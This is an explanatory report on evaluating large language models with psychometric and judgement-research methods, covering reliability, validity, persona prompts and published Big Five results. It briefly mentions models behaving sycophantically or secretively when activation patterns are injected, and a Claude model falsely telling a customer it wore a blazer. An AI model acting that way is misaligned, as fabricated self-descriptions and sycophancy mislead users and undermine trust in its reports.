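# Using psychometrics and judgement research to evaluate large language models

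## How psychologists measure traits and biases, and how a language model answers

Psychometrics is the science of psychological measurement. Psychometricians build tests of attributes such as intelligence, personality and values, and work out how far to trust the scores. Psychologists who research judgement and decision-making study the systematic errors people make when they estimate, infer and choose. In the 2020s researchers began to apply methods from both fields to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model a personality questionnaire, a gamble or a problem that misleads most people, and score its replies largely by rules that psychologists wrote for humans.

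The idea of giving psychological tests to machines predates language models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, trace it to a program, described by Evans in 1964, that solved parts of intelligence tests, and to calls in the early 2000s for a "psychometric AI" that would excel at every established test of mental ability. Much current work has a different aim. An ordinary AI benchmark, a set of problems with known answers, serves mainly to rank systems by performance. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, want to describe how a model behaves and infer what underlies that behaviour.

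### Items, scales and keying

Psychologists cannot observe neuroticism or risk preference directly, so they infer such properties, which they call constructs, from people's responses. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect their test results to reflect. An item is one question, statement or task in a test, and an instrument is a set of items scored together to measure one construct. A questionnaire can contain several instruments. Most personality questionnaires rely on self-report, in which respondents rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a behavioural task, the score comes from choices, such as how often someone takes a gamble over a sure payment.

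Here is an invented four-item instrument for orderliness, with the answers of two imaginary respondents.

| Statement | Keying | Anna's rating | Anna's score | Ben's rating | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I keep my things in order. | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I plan a task before I start it. | forward | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| I leave things lying around. | reverse | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| I put off tidying up. | reverse | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
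| Total | | | 18 | | 12 |

Agreement with a forward-keyed item counts towards the trait, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item counts against it, so the scorer subtracts reverse-keyed ratings from 6. Anna describes herself as orderly. Ben agrees with everything, including statements that contradict each other, so his score is the midpoint of the possible range. With four forward-keyed items, he would have scored 16 and seemed nearly as orderly as Anna. Psychologists call his habit a response bias, which is a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Balanced keying cancels the effect of Ben's bias on his total, but it doesn't show how orderly he actually is.

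In *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a guide to building tests, Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025) advise using reverse-keyed items sparingly. These items confuse some respondents, especially when the writer has only added a "not", and they tend to separate high scorers from low scorers less well than other items do.

### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

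Reliability is the degree to which a measurement is consistent across items, occasions or wordings. Classical test theory starts from the assumption that an observed score is the sum of a true score and random error, and a reliable test is one with little error. (Item response theory, an alternative, is a family of models that estimate respondents' ability and items' difficulty together.) A researcher can check consistency over time by giving the same test twice. Checking consistency across items takes only one sitting, and the usual statistic for it is Cronbach's alpha:

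α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much scores differ between respondents. If the items have nothing in common, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If they rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. Cronbach (1951) showed in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* that alpha is the average of the reliability estimates from every possible way of splitting a test into halves.

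Suppose that each of the four orderliness items has a variance of 1 and that every pair correlates at .30. The variance of the total score is the sum of the four item variances plus twice the correlation for each of the six pairs, or 4 + 12 × .30 = 7.6. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/7.6), or .63. By the conventions that Stefana and colleagues report, .70 is adequate, .80 good and .90 excellent, so this instrument's alpha is below adequate. Adding six items with the same variance and correlations would raise it to .81.

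Alpha calls for caution partly because it rises with the number of items. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated that a three-item test needs an average correlation of .57 between items to reach an alpha of .80, while a ten-item test needs only .28. A worse problem is that alpha reveals very little about how many things a test measures. Cortina compared a four-item test in which all pairs correlated at .30 with another in which two pairs correlated at .70 and the other four at .10. Alpha was .63 for both, although the second set of items plainly falls into two clusters. If those clusters were the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements about orderliness, respondents would be reacting to the wording at least as much as to the content, and alpha would not show this.

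Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations among all the items. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number that expresses how strongly the two are related. Exploratory factor analysis derives the grouping of items from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests how well a grouping the researcher specified beforehand fits the data. A factor is only a pattern in the correlations, and Stefana and colleagues warn that negatively worded items can form a factor of their own purely because of their wording.

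Even a test with a single factor and a high alpha can measure the wrong thing. The four statements might consistently measure how much people want to seem tidy. They might also be near-copies of one another, and *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) treats an alpha above .90 as a possible sign of such redundancy. The paper adds that alpha is a property of the scores from a particular sample, so investigators should recalculate it each time they give the test. An alpha calculated from students' answers therefore doesn't show how consistently a language model answers the same test.

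### Validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with a hypothetical test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an examination. That correlation shows predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts behaviour measured separately, and it is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might equally measure academic ambition. In the example, the test also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against ambition as the explanation.

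Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent validity means that independent measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of other constructs. To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. They treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones.

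Campbell and Fiske found poor evidence of validity in the studies of human traits they assembled. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with peer ratings of honesty but at only .13 with a word-association measure of courtesy, so the method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. When officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership, only one of eleven variables passed even a lenient test of validity. The subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated with one another at .23 to .31, no better than they correlated with subtests of general mental alertness in the same format, which left little reason to believe in a separate social intelligence. These failures are relevant when a model's self-report disagrees with its behaviour, because people's self-reports often match their behaviour poorly too.

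Comparing two populations also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both. Psychometricians first check whether the items group into the same factors in each population, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether people with the same level of the trait give the same ratings in both populations. If this last check fails, the raw averages are not comparable. For example, if it is polite in one country to deny being tidy, people there will score lower on the orderliness items than equally orderly people elsewhere, and the difference in averages will reflect a difference in manners, not in orderliness.

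### How a human scale comes into being

Stefana and colleagues divide the construction of a scale into eighteen steps. They come down to five tasks:

1. **Define the construct.** The developers review earlier work, check that no existing instrument will do, and write down what the construct covers and how many dimensions they expect.
2. **Write items.** They draft three or four times as many as the final version needs, and a panel of three to ten experts reviews them for relevance and clarity.
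3. **Pilot.** They interview five to fifteen members of the target population about how they understand each item, revise, and then collect answers from a large sample. One common grading rates 300 respondents as good and 1,000 as excellent.
4. **Factor-analyse.** They explore the structure, drop weak items, and confirm the result, preferably in a second sample. They also test for invariance across groups.
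5. **Validate.** They estimate reliability and compare the scores with other measures and with outside outcomes.

All of this evidence comes from people. A researcher who gives an existing questionnaire to a language model can reuse the items and the scoring key, but has to establish again what the scores mean.

### Two versions of one problem

Psychologists who study judgement instead start from a standard of correctness and look for conditions under which people depart from it in a predictable direction. They call such a departure a cognitive bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded much of this research, gave a simple example in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, so they overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in clear air. The standard here is the true distance, which anyone can measure.

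Many choices have no true answer to compare with. For these the experimenter writes two versions of a vignette, a short scenario that ends in a question or choice, and makes them differ only in something that should not matter. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. For 152 of them, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option won 72 percent of the choices. Another 155 participants read about the same outcomes as deaths: 400 would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Now only 22 percent took the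 certain option. (Prospect theory is the explanation that Tversky and Kahneman offered.)

A cautious person can reasonably prefer the certain option and a bold person the gamble, so neither choice is a mistake on its own. But the two groups faced the same outcomes and still chose differently. Calling that difference a bias requires accepting the norm that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) named this norm invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. One of the violations they discussed comes from a 1982 study of medical decisions by McNeil and colleagues. In that study, 18 percent of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when statistics on lung cancer treatment gave the number of patients who survived, and 44 percent did when the same statistics gave the number who died. Experienced physicians were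 no less susceptible than patients.

Some norms of rational choice are more widely accepted than others. Tversky and Kahneman thought invariance was close to undeniable, along with dominance, the rule that one should never pick an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. They acknowledged that many theorists reject cancellation, the rule that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which all options lead to the same result. Someone who breaks the cancellation rule therefore departs from one theory of rational choice, but whether this is an error is debatable. The two versions of a problem must also be equivalent for a change of mind between them to count as an error. If readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", they would be facing a different problem and could sensibly change their minds.

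### How a language model answers a test

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, including the user's instructions and the tokens it has already produced. If a researcher gives a model the statement "I keep my things in order" and tells it to reply with a number from 1 to 5, the model first computes a probability for each number, for example 2 percent for "1", 8 percent for "2", 20 percent for "3", 60 percent for "4" and 10 percent for "5".

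A researcher can turn these probabilities into a score in several ways. If the provider discloses them, the researcher can average the ratings, weighted by probability, to get 3.68. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token, so the answer is 4. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. In this example, "4" comes up 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 86 percent at 0.5 and about 39 percent at 2. Because one sampled answer is weak evidence, careful experimenters draw many and report the distribution.

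Alpha requires respondents who differ from one another, and repeated samples from one model do not provide them. If someone runs the orderliness instrument a hundred times on one model, with every statement in a fresh conversation, the ratings of each statement vary independently of the ratings of the others. The items therefore do not correlate, and alpha comes out near zero however steady the model's average answers are. Researchers can get varied respondents by testing many models or by using persona prompts, which are instructions to answer as a described person or character.

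When a model answers several items in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the input for the next one. A model that has just given itself a 5 for planning may give a matching answer about tidying up, so some of the consistency between items can come from the transcript. Asking each item in a new conversation removes that influence. It also lets researchers give the same model both versions of the disease problem without the first affecting its answer to the second, whereas Tversky and Kahneman needed two groups of people.

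Two stages of training also affect how a language model answers questions about itself. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Given a questionnaire item, a base model may continue with more items instead of answering. Developers then train the base model further on examples of good replies and on human judgements of its output, so that it follows instructions. Most studies use these instruction-tuned models because the public does.

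A model may answer differently after a change in wording that a person would hardly notice. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted benchmark scores. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore recommend treating a questionnaire score as a property of a model under a particular prompt, not of the model in general.

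Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can get many models to do this by telling them to think step by step, and developers train reasoning models to do it at length by default. In this report, conversational models are those without this training. Because the final answer depends on the reasoning the model has just written, the probabilities for "1" to "5" can change from one run to the next. The same model may therefore give different results depending on whether the experimenter allows reasoning.

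Contamination is the presence of a test, or discussion of it, in a model's training data. The disease problem has circulated for over four decades, usually with its explanation attached. If a model picks the same programme in both versions, researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether it weighed the outcomes consistently or repeated what it learned from those explanations. Earlier models showed several classic biases that later models largely did not, and Hagendorff and colleagues raise contamination as a possible explanation; the other is better reasoning. To guard against contamination, experimenters can write new vignettes with a different setting and different numbers. Questionnaires have no correct answers to memorise, but many scoring keys are public, and a model that has learned them can connect a statement about tidiness with the trait it is meant to measure.

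## Arguments over whether human tests can measure a language model

### The case for borrowing

The argument for bringing psychometrics into AI evaluation starts from the fact that benchmarks have fixed tasks, while people give general-purpose systems tasks that nobody specified in advance. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. BIG-Bench covers some biology and medicine, but it can't show how a model would do as a general medical assistant, because the range of possible requests is practically unlimited.

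Their next premise is that a fairly small number of constructs underlies performance on many tasks, so measuring those constructs helps predict performance on untested tasks. Someone who only wants a program to drive a car should test it on driving, but a measure of spatial reasoning would be more useful for learning whether a system can navigate a new environment, recognise a rotated shape and draw up plans for an engine. In people, personality measures predict outcomes such as health, job satisfaction and criminal activity. For models, Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for much of the variation. The last premise is that psychometricians already know how to identify constructs, write items for them and check the results.

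The argument depends most on its premise about constructs, which is also the least supported. Wang and colleagues call the premise a common assumption of behavioural science, and quote the psychometrician Thurstone, who said that to deny it was to affirm "the primary chaos of nature". The factor analysis provides some evidence for it, but only for abilities. It gives no reason to expect that a few personality traits can explain how a model behaves towards users.

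Even if every premise holds, it follows only that evaluators should borrow psychometric methods. Borrowing the human tests also requires assuming that models trained on human text share human constructs, which Wang and colleagues think may well be false. For instance, processing speed indicates intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already made a similar distinction for intelligence tests. Developers can look at the tasks and program the solutions by hand, as Evans did in the 1960s, so it is better to use the principles of test design to write new tasks.

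Hagendorff and colleagues add a practical argument for behavioural experiments, which need only inputs and outputs. Academics can run them on commercial models whose internals the companies keep secret, and they work as well on very large models as on small ones. Inferring the cause of a behaviour is difficult, so an experimenter has to predict what a model with the construct would do and what a model without it would do, and then add controls that rule out other explanations. For this reason, Hagendorff and colleagues trust such experiments more than self-report.

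### The case against

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a language model a personality test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died. They see two mismatches between the test and the model. First, psychometricians calibrated the test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and no model belongs to it. Second, the theory behind the test describes how beings with bodies and social lives behave, and models may have different regularities worth naming.

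A human-like score is weak evidence. Most of these studies use the Big Five, which describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In one human sample, the average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Someone who agreed with every statement would also score close to those averages on a questionnaire with balanced keying, where agreement raises the score on half the statements and lowers it on the other half.

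The robot analogy assumes part of what is in dispute. Everyone knows what a pulse is and that robots lack one, but Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. Researchers can, however, check whether the measurement model used for humans fits language models' answers.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed critique in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They review published Big Five results on language models against six features that psychologists commonly require of a personality trait, and conclude that models do not fully satisfy any of the six.

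A trait should be an internal cause of behaviour, and the evidence that language models have traits in this sense is mixed. Some studies report acceptable consistency between test items, while others found that the answers varied with the test format. Zierahn and colleagues side with researchers who think the answers merely reproduce patterns in the training text. The best reply comes from work on models' internals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who found patterns of activity that occur when a model processes text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Injecting these patterns made the AI assistant behave in the same way. A model can therefore predict words and still have internal causes of trait-like behaviour, but the experiment does not show whether questionnaire scores measure them.

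Zierahn and colleagues find too little evidence to judge whether models' scores are stable over time. A defender of the tests could argue that a released model is in one sense steadier than any person, because its weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine its output) do not change from week to week. But a stable score can be uninformative. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin (2025) points out that a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time. He also reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had stable Big Five personality scores for about four months, but that a prompt assigning it a character could shift them.

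The main evidence that models are inconsistent across situations is that their scores change with the wording of the prompt, the assigned character and the conversation partner. Zierahn and colleagues find hardly any evidence of consistency. However, people are also quieter in a library than at a party, so psychologists mostly want to know whether the person who talks more in one place also talks more in the other. Models do better on this weaker requirement. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models dilemmas in which each of two acceptable options expressed a different cultural value. The ranking of the models largely held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale. *GYROval* also cites a study that rated emotions and Big Five traits in texts by nine models in five contexts. Agreement between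 the rankings averaged .66, where 1 is perfect.

Language models sometimes give inconsistent answers even when nothing relevant has changed. In a study that Lin describes, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. This differs from a person being quieter in a library, because the labels have no bearing on whom to save.

Traits should also distinguish individuals, but according to Zierahn and colleagues, most studies find the same flattering profile in every model, with high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. This objection is weaker than it looks, because models with the same profile can still differ in degree, and the stable rankings in *GYROval* require that models differ in something. But if all the scores are near the desirable end, the remaining differences are small and only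 a precise test can detect them.

The evidence that scores matter for behaviour is also mixed. Telling a model to be extraverted changes the posts it writes, but this is weak evidence for the questionnaire, because the instruction may change the answers and the posts separately. Without such instructions, self-reports have often failed to predict honesty or sycophancy. A defender of the tests can attribute these failures to the self-report format. Lin cites an inventory that instead infers how positive or negative a model's outlook is from its responses to 5,000 neutral words, and its scores correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text the model generated. But both measures concern the tone of words, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms the result is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

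Zierahn and colleagues are most dismissive about the sixth feature, usefulness as a description, and point to items such as "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". A model does not attend parties or own belongings. It often refuses to answer, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a refusal rate of about 30 percent on standard human scales. When a model does answer, it may describe a life it does not have. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

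One reply is to treat the item as an indicator of other behaviour and ignore its literal content. If models that agreed with the party statement also wrote livelier replies, the item would be useful even if it is absurd. Hagendorff and colleagues defend psychological vocabulary on similar grounds. They argue that a psychological term can explain patterns in behaviour even where no single component of the network corresponds to it, as is also true of brains.

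"Fully" is a demanding standard, and Zierahn and colleagues do not say how much stability or consistency would be enough. Many measures of human traits would fail a strict version of it, as Campbell and Fiske found. The critique shows that a model's score should not be read as if it were a person's. It does not rule out traits in models, and Zierahn and colleagues propose looking for stable characteristics specific to models, such as how strictly a model follows instructions.

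### Who the respondent is

To measure stability, consistency or individual differences, researchers must know which answers come from the same respondent. This is obvious with people, but when a language model takes a test, the respondent could be its weights, the model together with its system prompt (standing instructions a developer or business puts before the conversation), a single conversation, or a persona that several models can play.

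Philosophers face a related problem when they ask which of these would be the mind, if there is one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reject the hardware, because a conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can serve several conversations at once. They think the strongest candidates are the model as it runs in a single conversation and two options that involve personas. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a conversation contains a lasting subject, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step of text generation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also retrieves internal results from earlier tokens. By their count, Llama 3 70B, an older open model, draws on 64,000 such connections when it processes the 101st token.

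A psychometrician can leave questions about the mind to philosophers but still has to choose a unit of analysis, and that choice can reverse a result. Suppose a researcher gives the four orderliness statements to two models, prompting each to act as an accountant in some conversations and as an easy-going artist in others, with a hundred conversations for each combination of model and persona. Model A averages 18 as the accountant and 10 as the artist, and model B averages 16 and 8. Within each combination, sampling produces a variance of 1. The total variance is 18, of which the persona contributes 16, the model 1 and sampling 1.

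| Respondent | Variance between respondents | Variance within respondents | Share between respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| A model with its system prompt | 17 | 1 | 94% |
| A persona, whichever model plays it | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| A single conversation | 18 | unknown | unknown |

A researcher comparing the two models' weights would conclude that the test barely distinguishes them, while one comparing finished products, each with its own prompt, would find it excellent. Holding the prompt constant raises the share attributed to the weights to a half, but the result then applies only under that prompt.

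The shares also limit how well the scores can predict other measures. Lin notes that in classical test theory, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If a researcher treats each share as the reliability of a score from one conversation, the correlation cannot exceed .24 for the weights or .97 for a model with its prompt.

Treating each conversation as a respondent turns two models into 400 participants. Lin warns against this because all the conversations with one model share the same weights and training, so counting them as independent people makes the results look far more precise than they are. Wang and colleagues suggest treating a model as one person if its answers vary about as little as one person's do on different days, and as a population if they vary as much as answers from different people. That rule would count an actor who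 read two parts as two people. Choosing the unit by the purpose of the test seems better. A business that will write its own prompts needs to compare weights over many prompts, while someone choosing between finished chatbots needs to test each model together with the prompt it comes with.

### Three claims a score can support

If a model strongly agrees with "I worry about the future", a researcher might conclude that the model is anxious, that it imitates anxious people, or that it will produce certain kinds of output elsewhere. Each conclusion needs different evidence. Lin's dual-validity framework requires both psychometric evidence about what a score means and the experimental controls needed to support causal claims. Researchers need both because they often use the same output as a measurement and as the result of an experiment. Stronger claims need more evidence. Describing a model's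 behaviour in psychological terms requires evidence of reliability and construct validity, simulating people also requires a match with human data, and drawing conclusions about human thought requires evidence about the processes inside the model.

The claim that the model has the trait is the hardest to test. The strictest account, which Lin takes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, requires that the attribute exist in the respondent and that changes in it cause changes in the score. For anxiety, an experimenter could look for an internal pattern linked to worry, strengthen and weaken it, and see whether the questionnaire score and caution in unrelated tasks both change while orderliness stays the same. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks research on models' internals is still too fragmentary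 to support this account for complex abilities such as reasoning. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, in which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations. The test for anxiety would then be whether the scores of many models correlate with other measures as human anxiety scores do. But human writing already contains those relations, so models that imitate it well could pass without having the trait.

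The evidence needed also depends on the trait. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) are willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to models based on their behaviour, but are more cautious about conscious experience. Orderliness is one of the easier traits to ascribe if it only means a disposition to produce orderly work. Anxiety in the ordinary sense is harder because it includes a feeling, and no questionnaire can establish that a model feels anything.

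To test whether a model imitates anxious people, a researcher needs answers from a group of anxious people. The model should reproduce their averages, the spread of their answers and the relationships between items, even when the wording or format changes. Lin cites a study in which ChatGPT matched average political attitudes in the United States, but its answers varied too little and reversed some of the relationships between variables.

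Imitation also complicates experiments, because an experimenter who changes one detail of a vignette may also change how the model treats the others. In another study that Lin describes, researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8 to test simulated customers' reactions. The model responded as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and the simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt can fix this, but it also draws attention to them.

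Imitating a trait may be compatible with having it. Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the Assistant, the character whose replies it generates. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and values, but doubt that the network has any. On this view, the Assistant could have a trait even though the network is only simulating someone who has it.

A researcher can claim that a score predicts a model's outputs without taking a position on any of this. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, call models "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are psychological subjects in the human sense. To test the claim, a researcher would record the scores first, then collect behaviour in separate tasks from models that were not used to design the test, and see how well the scores predict it. The scores should also predict behaviour better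 than something simpler, such as a small sample of the model's ordinary replies. If they don't, there is little reason to use the questionnaire. The correlation also has to be checked again whenever a company updates the model, which it can do without changing the model's name.

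## Personality and value questionnaires given to language models

Early studies often gave a few models many questionnaires and compared their average scores with human averages. In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined thirteen published scales into PsychoBench and gave it to five models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. The scales covered, among other things, the Big Five, the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), vocational interests and empathy. The human averages came from a different group for each scale, such as 470 American psychology students for the Dark Triad and 151 Canadian workers for sex roles. A model could therefore look unusual on one scale and ordinary on another partly because different people had taken them. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) added tests of values and moral choices, and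 checked whether nine models' answers stayed consistent when the format changed.

### How researchers administer a questionnaire

A person taking a questionnaire reads the instructions once and then answers the items in order. For a model, the researcher has to write the whole situation into the prompt. In a typical prompt, the researcher tells the model to answer as someone whose favourite holiday is Halloween, gives it the statement "I keep my things in order", and ends with the rating scale. Many researchers leave out the persona and test the model's default character.

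The order of the answer options affects models' answers less than it used to. Li and colleagues found that it had little effect on GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 but a clearer effect on ChatGPT and the smaller Llama 3. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reversing the options changed the average score by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Most researchers let the model write a reply and extract the numerical answer from it, so they must decide how to handle refusals and malformed replies. Others calculate a score from the token probabilities, where the provider discloses them. This method always produces a score, even when the model would have refused in writing, so the score may describe an answer no user would ever see.

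Base models only continue text, so they need a different format. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) turns each item into an unfinished sentence in which a described person reports having marked a statement as true or false, and the model supplies the last word.

Finally, the researcher decides how many items to put in one prompt and what to change between runs. Studies differ widely on both, which explains much of their disagreement.

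### Do the scores meet human standards?

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did the most thorough validation in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, all now old. They gave each model two Big Five questionnaires from different research traditions, with 300 and 44 items, and eleven shorter tests of related constructs such as aggression and creativity.

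To get varied respondents, the team combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The biographies were mundane ("I like to remodel homes") and did not describe personality directly. Every respondent answered all 419 items, each in a separate prompt, and the team scored the answers from token probabilities.

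Instruction tuning improved reliability the most. For Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model with 62 billion parameters, the reliability coefficients averaged in the mid to high .90s. For the base model of the same size, alpha, one of these coefficients, ranged from −.55 to .67. Alpha is negative when items that should rise together move in opposite directions. Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, only Mistral 7B Instruct had inadequate reliability.

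To test validity, the team checked whether each trait's score on the long questionnaire correlated with its score on the short one (convergent validity). They also measured how much that correlation exceeded the trait's correlations with the other four traits (discriminant validity), and required an average gap of at least .40.

| Model | Training | Correlation with the same trait | Gap to the other traits |
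|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | instruction-tuned | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | instruction-tuned | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | .28 | .09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | .80 | .40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | .84 | .28 |
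| GPT-4o mini | instruction-tuned | .81 | .38 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | .90 | .48 |

Five models reached the required gap: Mixtral Instruct, GPT-4o and three large versions of Flan-PaLM. All six base models failed. The larger instruction-tuned models also did well on the eleven related tests. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement, and this correlation is also positive in people.

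For GPT-3.5 Turbo, subtracting the gap of .28 from the correlation of .84 leaves an average correlation of .56 between traits that are supposed to be different. For GPT-4o, that average is still .42, whereas the Big Five are only weakly related in people. Something other than the five traits must be making the scores correlate, possibly response bias.

All the variation behind these coefficients comes from changing the prompt given to one model, so a high correlation means that a biography which raises the extraversion score on one questionnaire also raises it on the other. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can play many people coherently, but we can't infer much from it about whether GPT-4o has a personality of its own or whether the questionnaire can distinguish it from another model.

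### Shifting scores with persona prompts

In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues tried to change the scores deliberately. They added trait adjectives from a list of 104 to the biographies and graded them with words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to make nine levels of each trait. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least .80.

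Model size affected how far the scores moved. Between the lowest and highest level, Flan-PaLM 540B's scores shifted by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 on the five-point scale, while Mistral 7B Instruct's shifted by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt targeted that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt also set the other four. Even then, Flan-PaLM 540B's and GPT-4o's scores on each trait shifted by an average of 2.5 points or more.

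The team then gave the same 2,250 persona prompts to four of the models and asked for social media posts. A separate program estimated personality from the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. The ratings also correlated with the trait levels requested in the prompts, with average rank correlations between .68 and .82 depending on the model. The weakest single result was openness in Flan-PaLM 540B, at .47.

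The comparison with people overstates how well the questionnaire predicts a model's behaviour, because a single instruction, such as to be "extremely talkative", shaped both the model's answers and its posts. The human participants received no such instruction. A fairer test would hold the prompt constant and check whether the remaining differences in scores predict differences in the posts. Serapio-García himself warns, in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively in a real task with the same prompt.

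Persona prompts also work on clinical scales. Vasiliuk and colleagues used the MMPI-2, a test of personality and psychopathology with 567 true-or-false statements. They added trait descriptions of varying intensity to 100 biographies and checked whether the scores moved in the right direction. In large instruction-tuned models, scores moved as expected 98 to 100 percent of the time for strong descriptions and 95 to 97 percent of the time for descriptions of the opposite trait. Base models were only about 4 percentage points worse, whereas the base models in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues failed. The sentence-completion format may have helped the base models tested by Vasiliuk and colleagues, but these models were also newer and the descriptions were much more explicit.

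The MMPI-2's built-in scales for detecting careless or distorted answers proved useful here. One model, Falcon-7B Instruct, answered "true" to 96 percent of the statements, so the team discarded its profile. Few of the other questionnaires in this literature would have revealed the problem.

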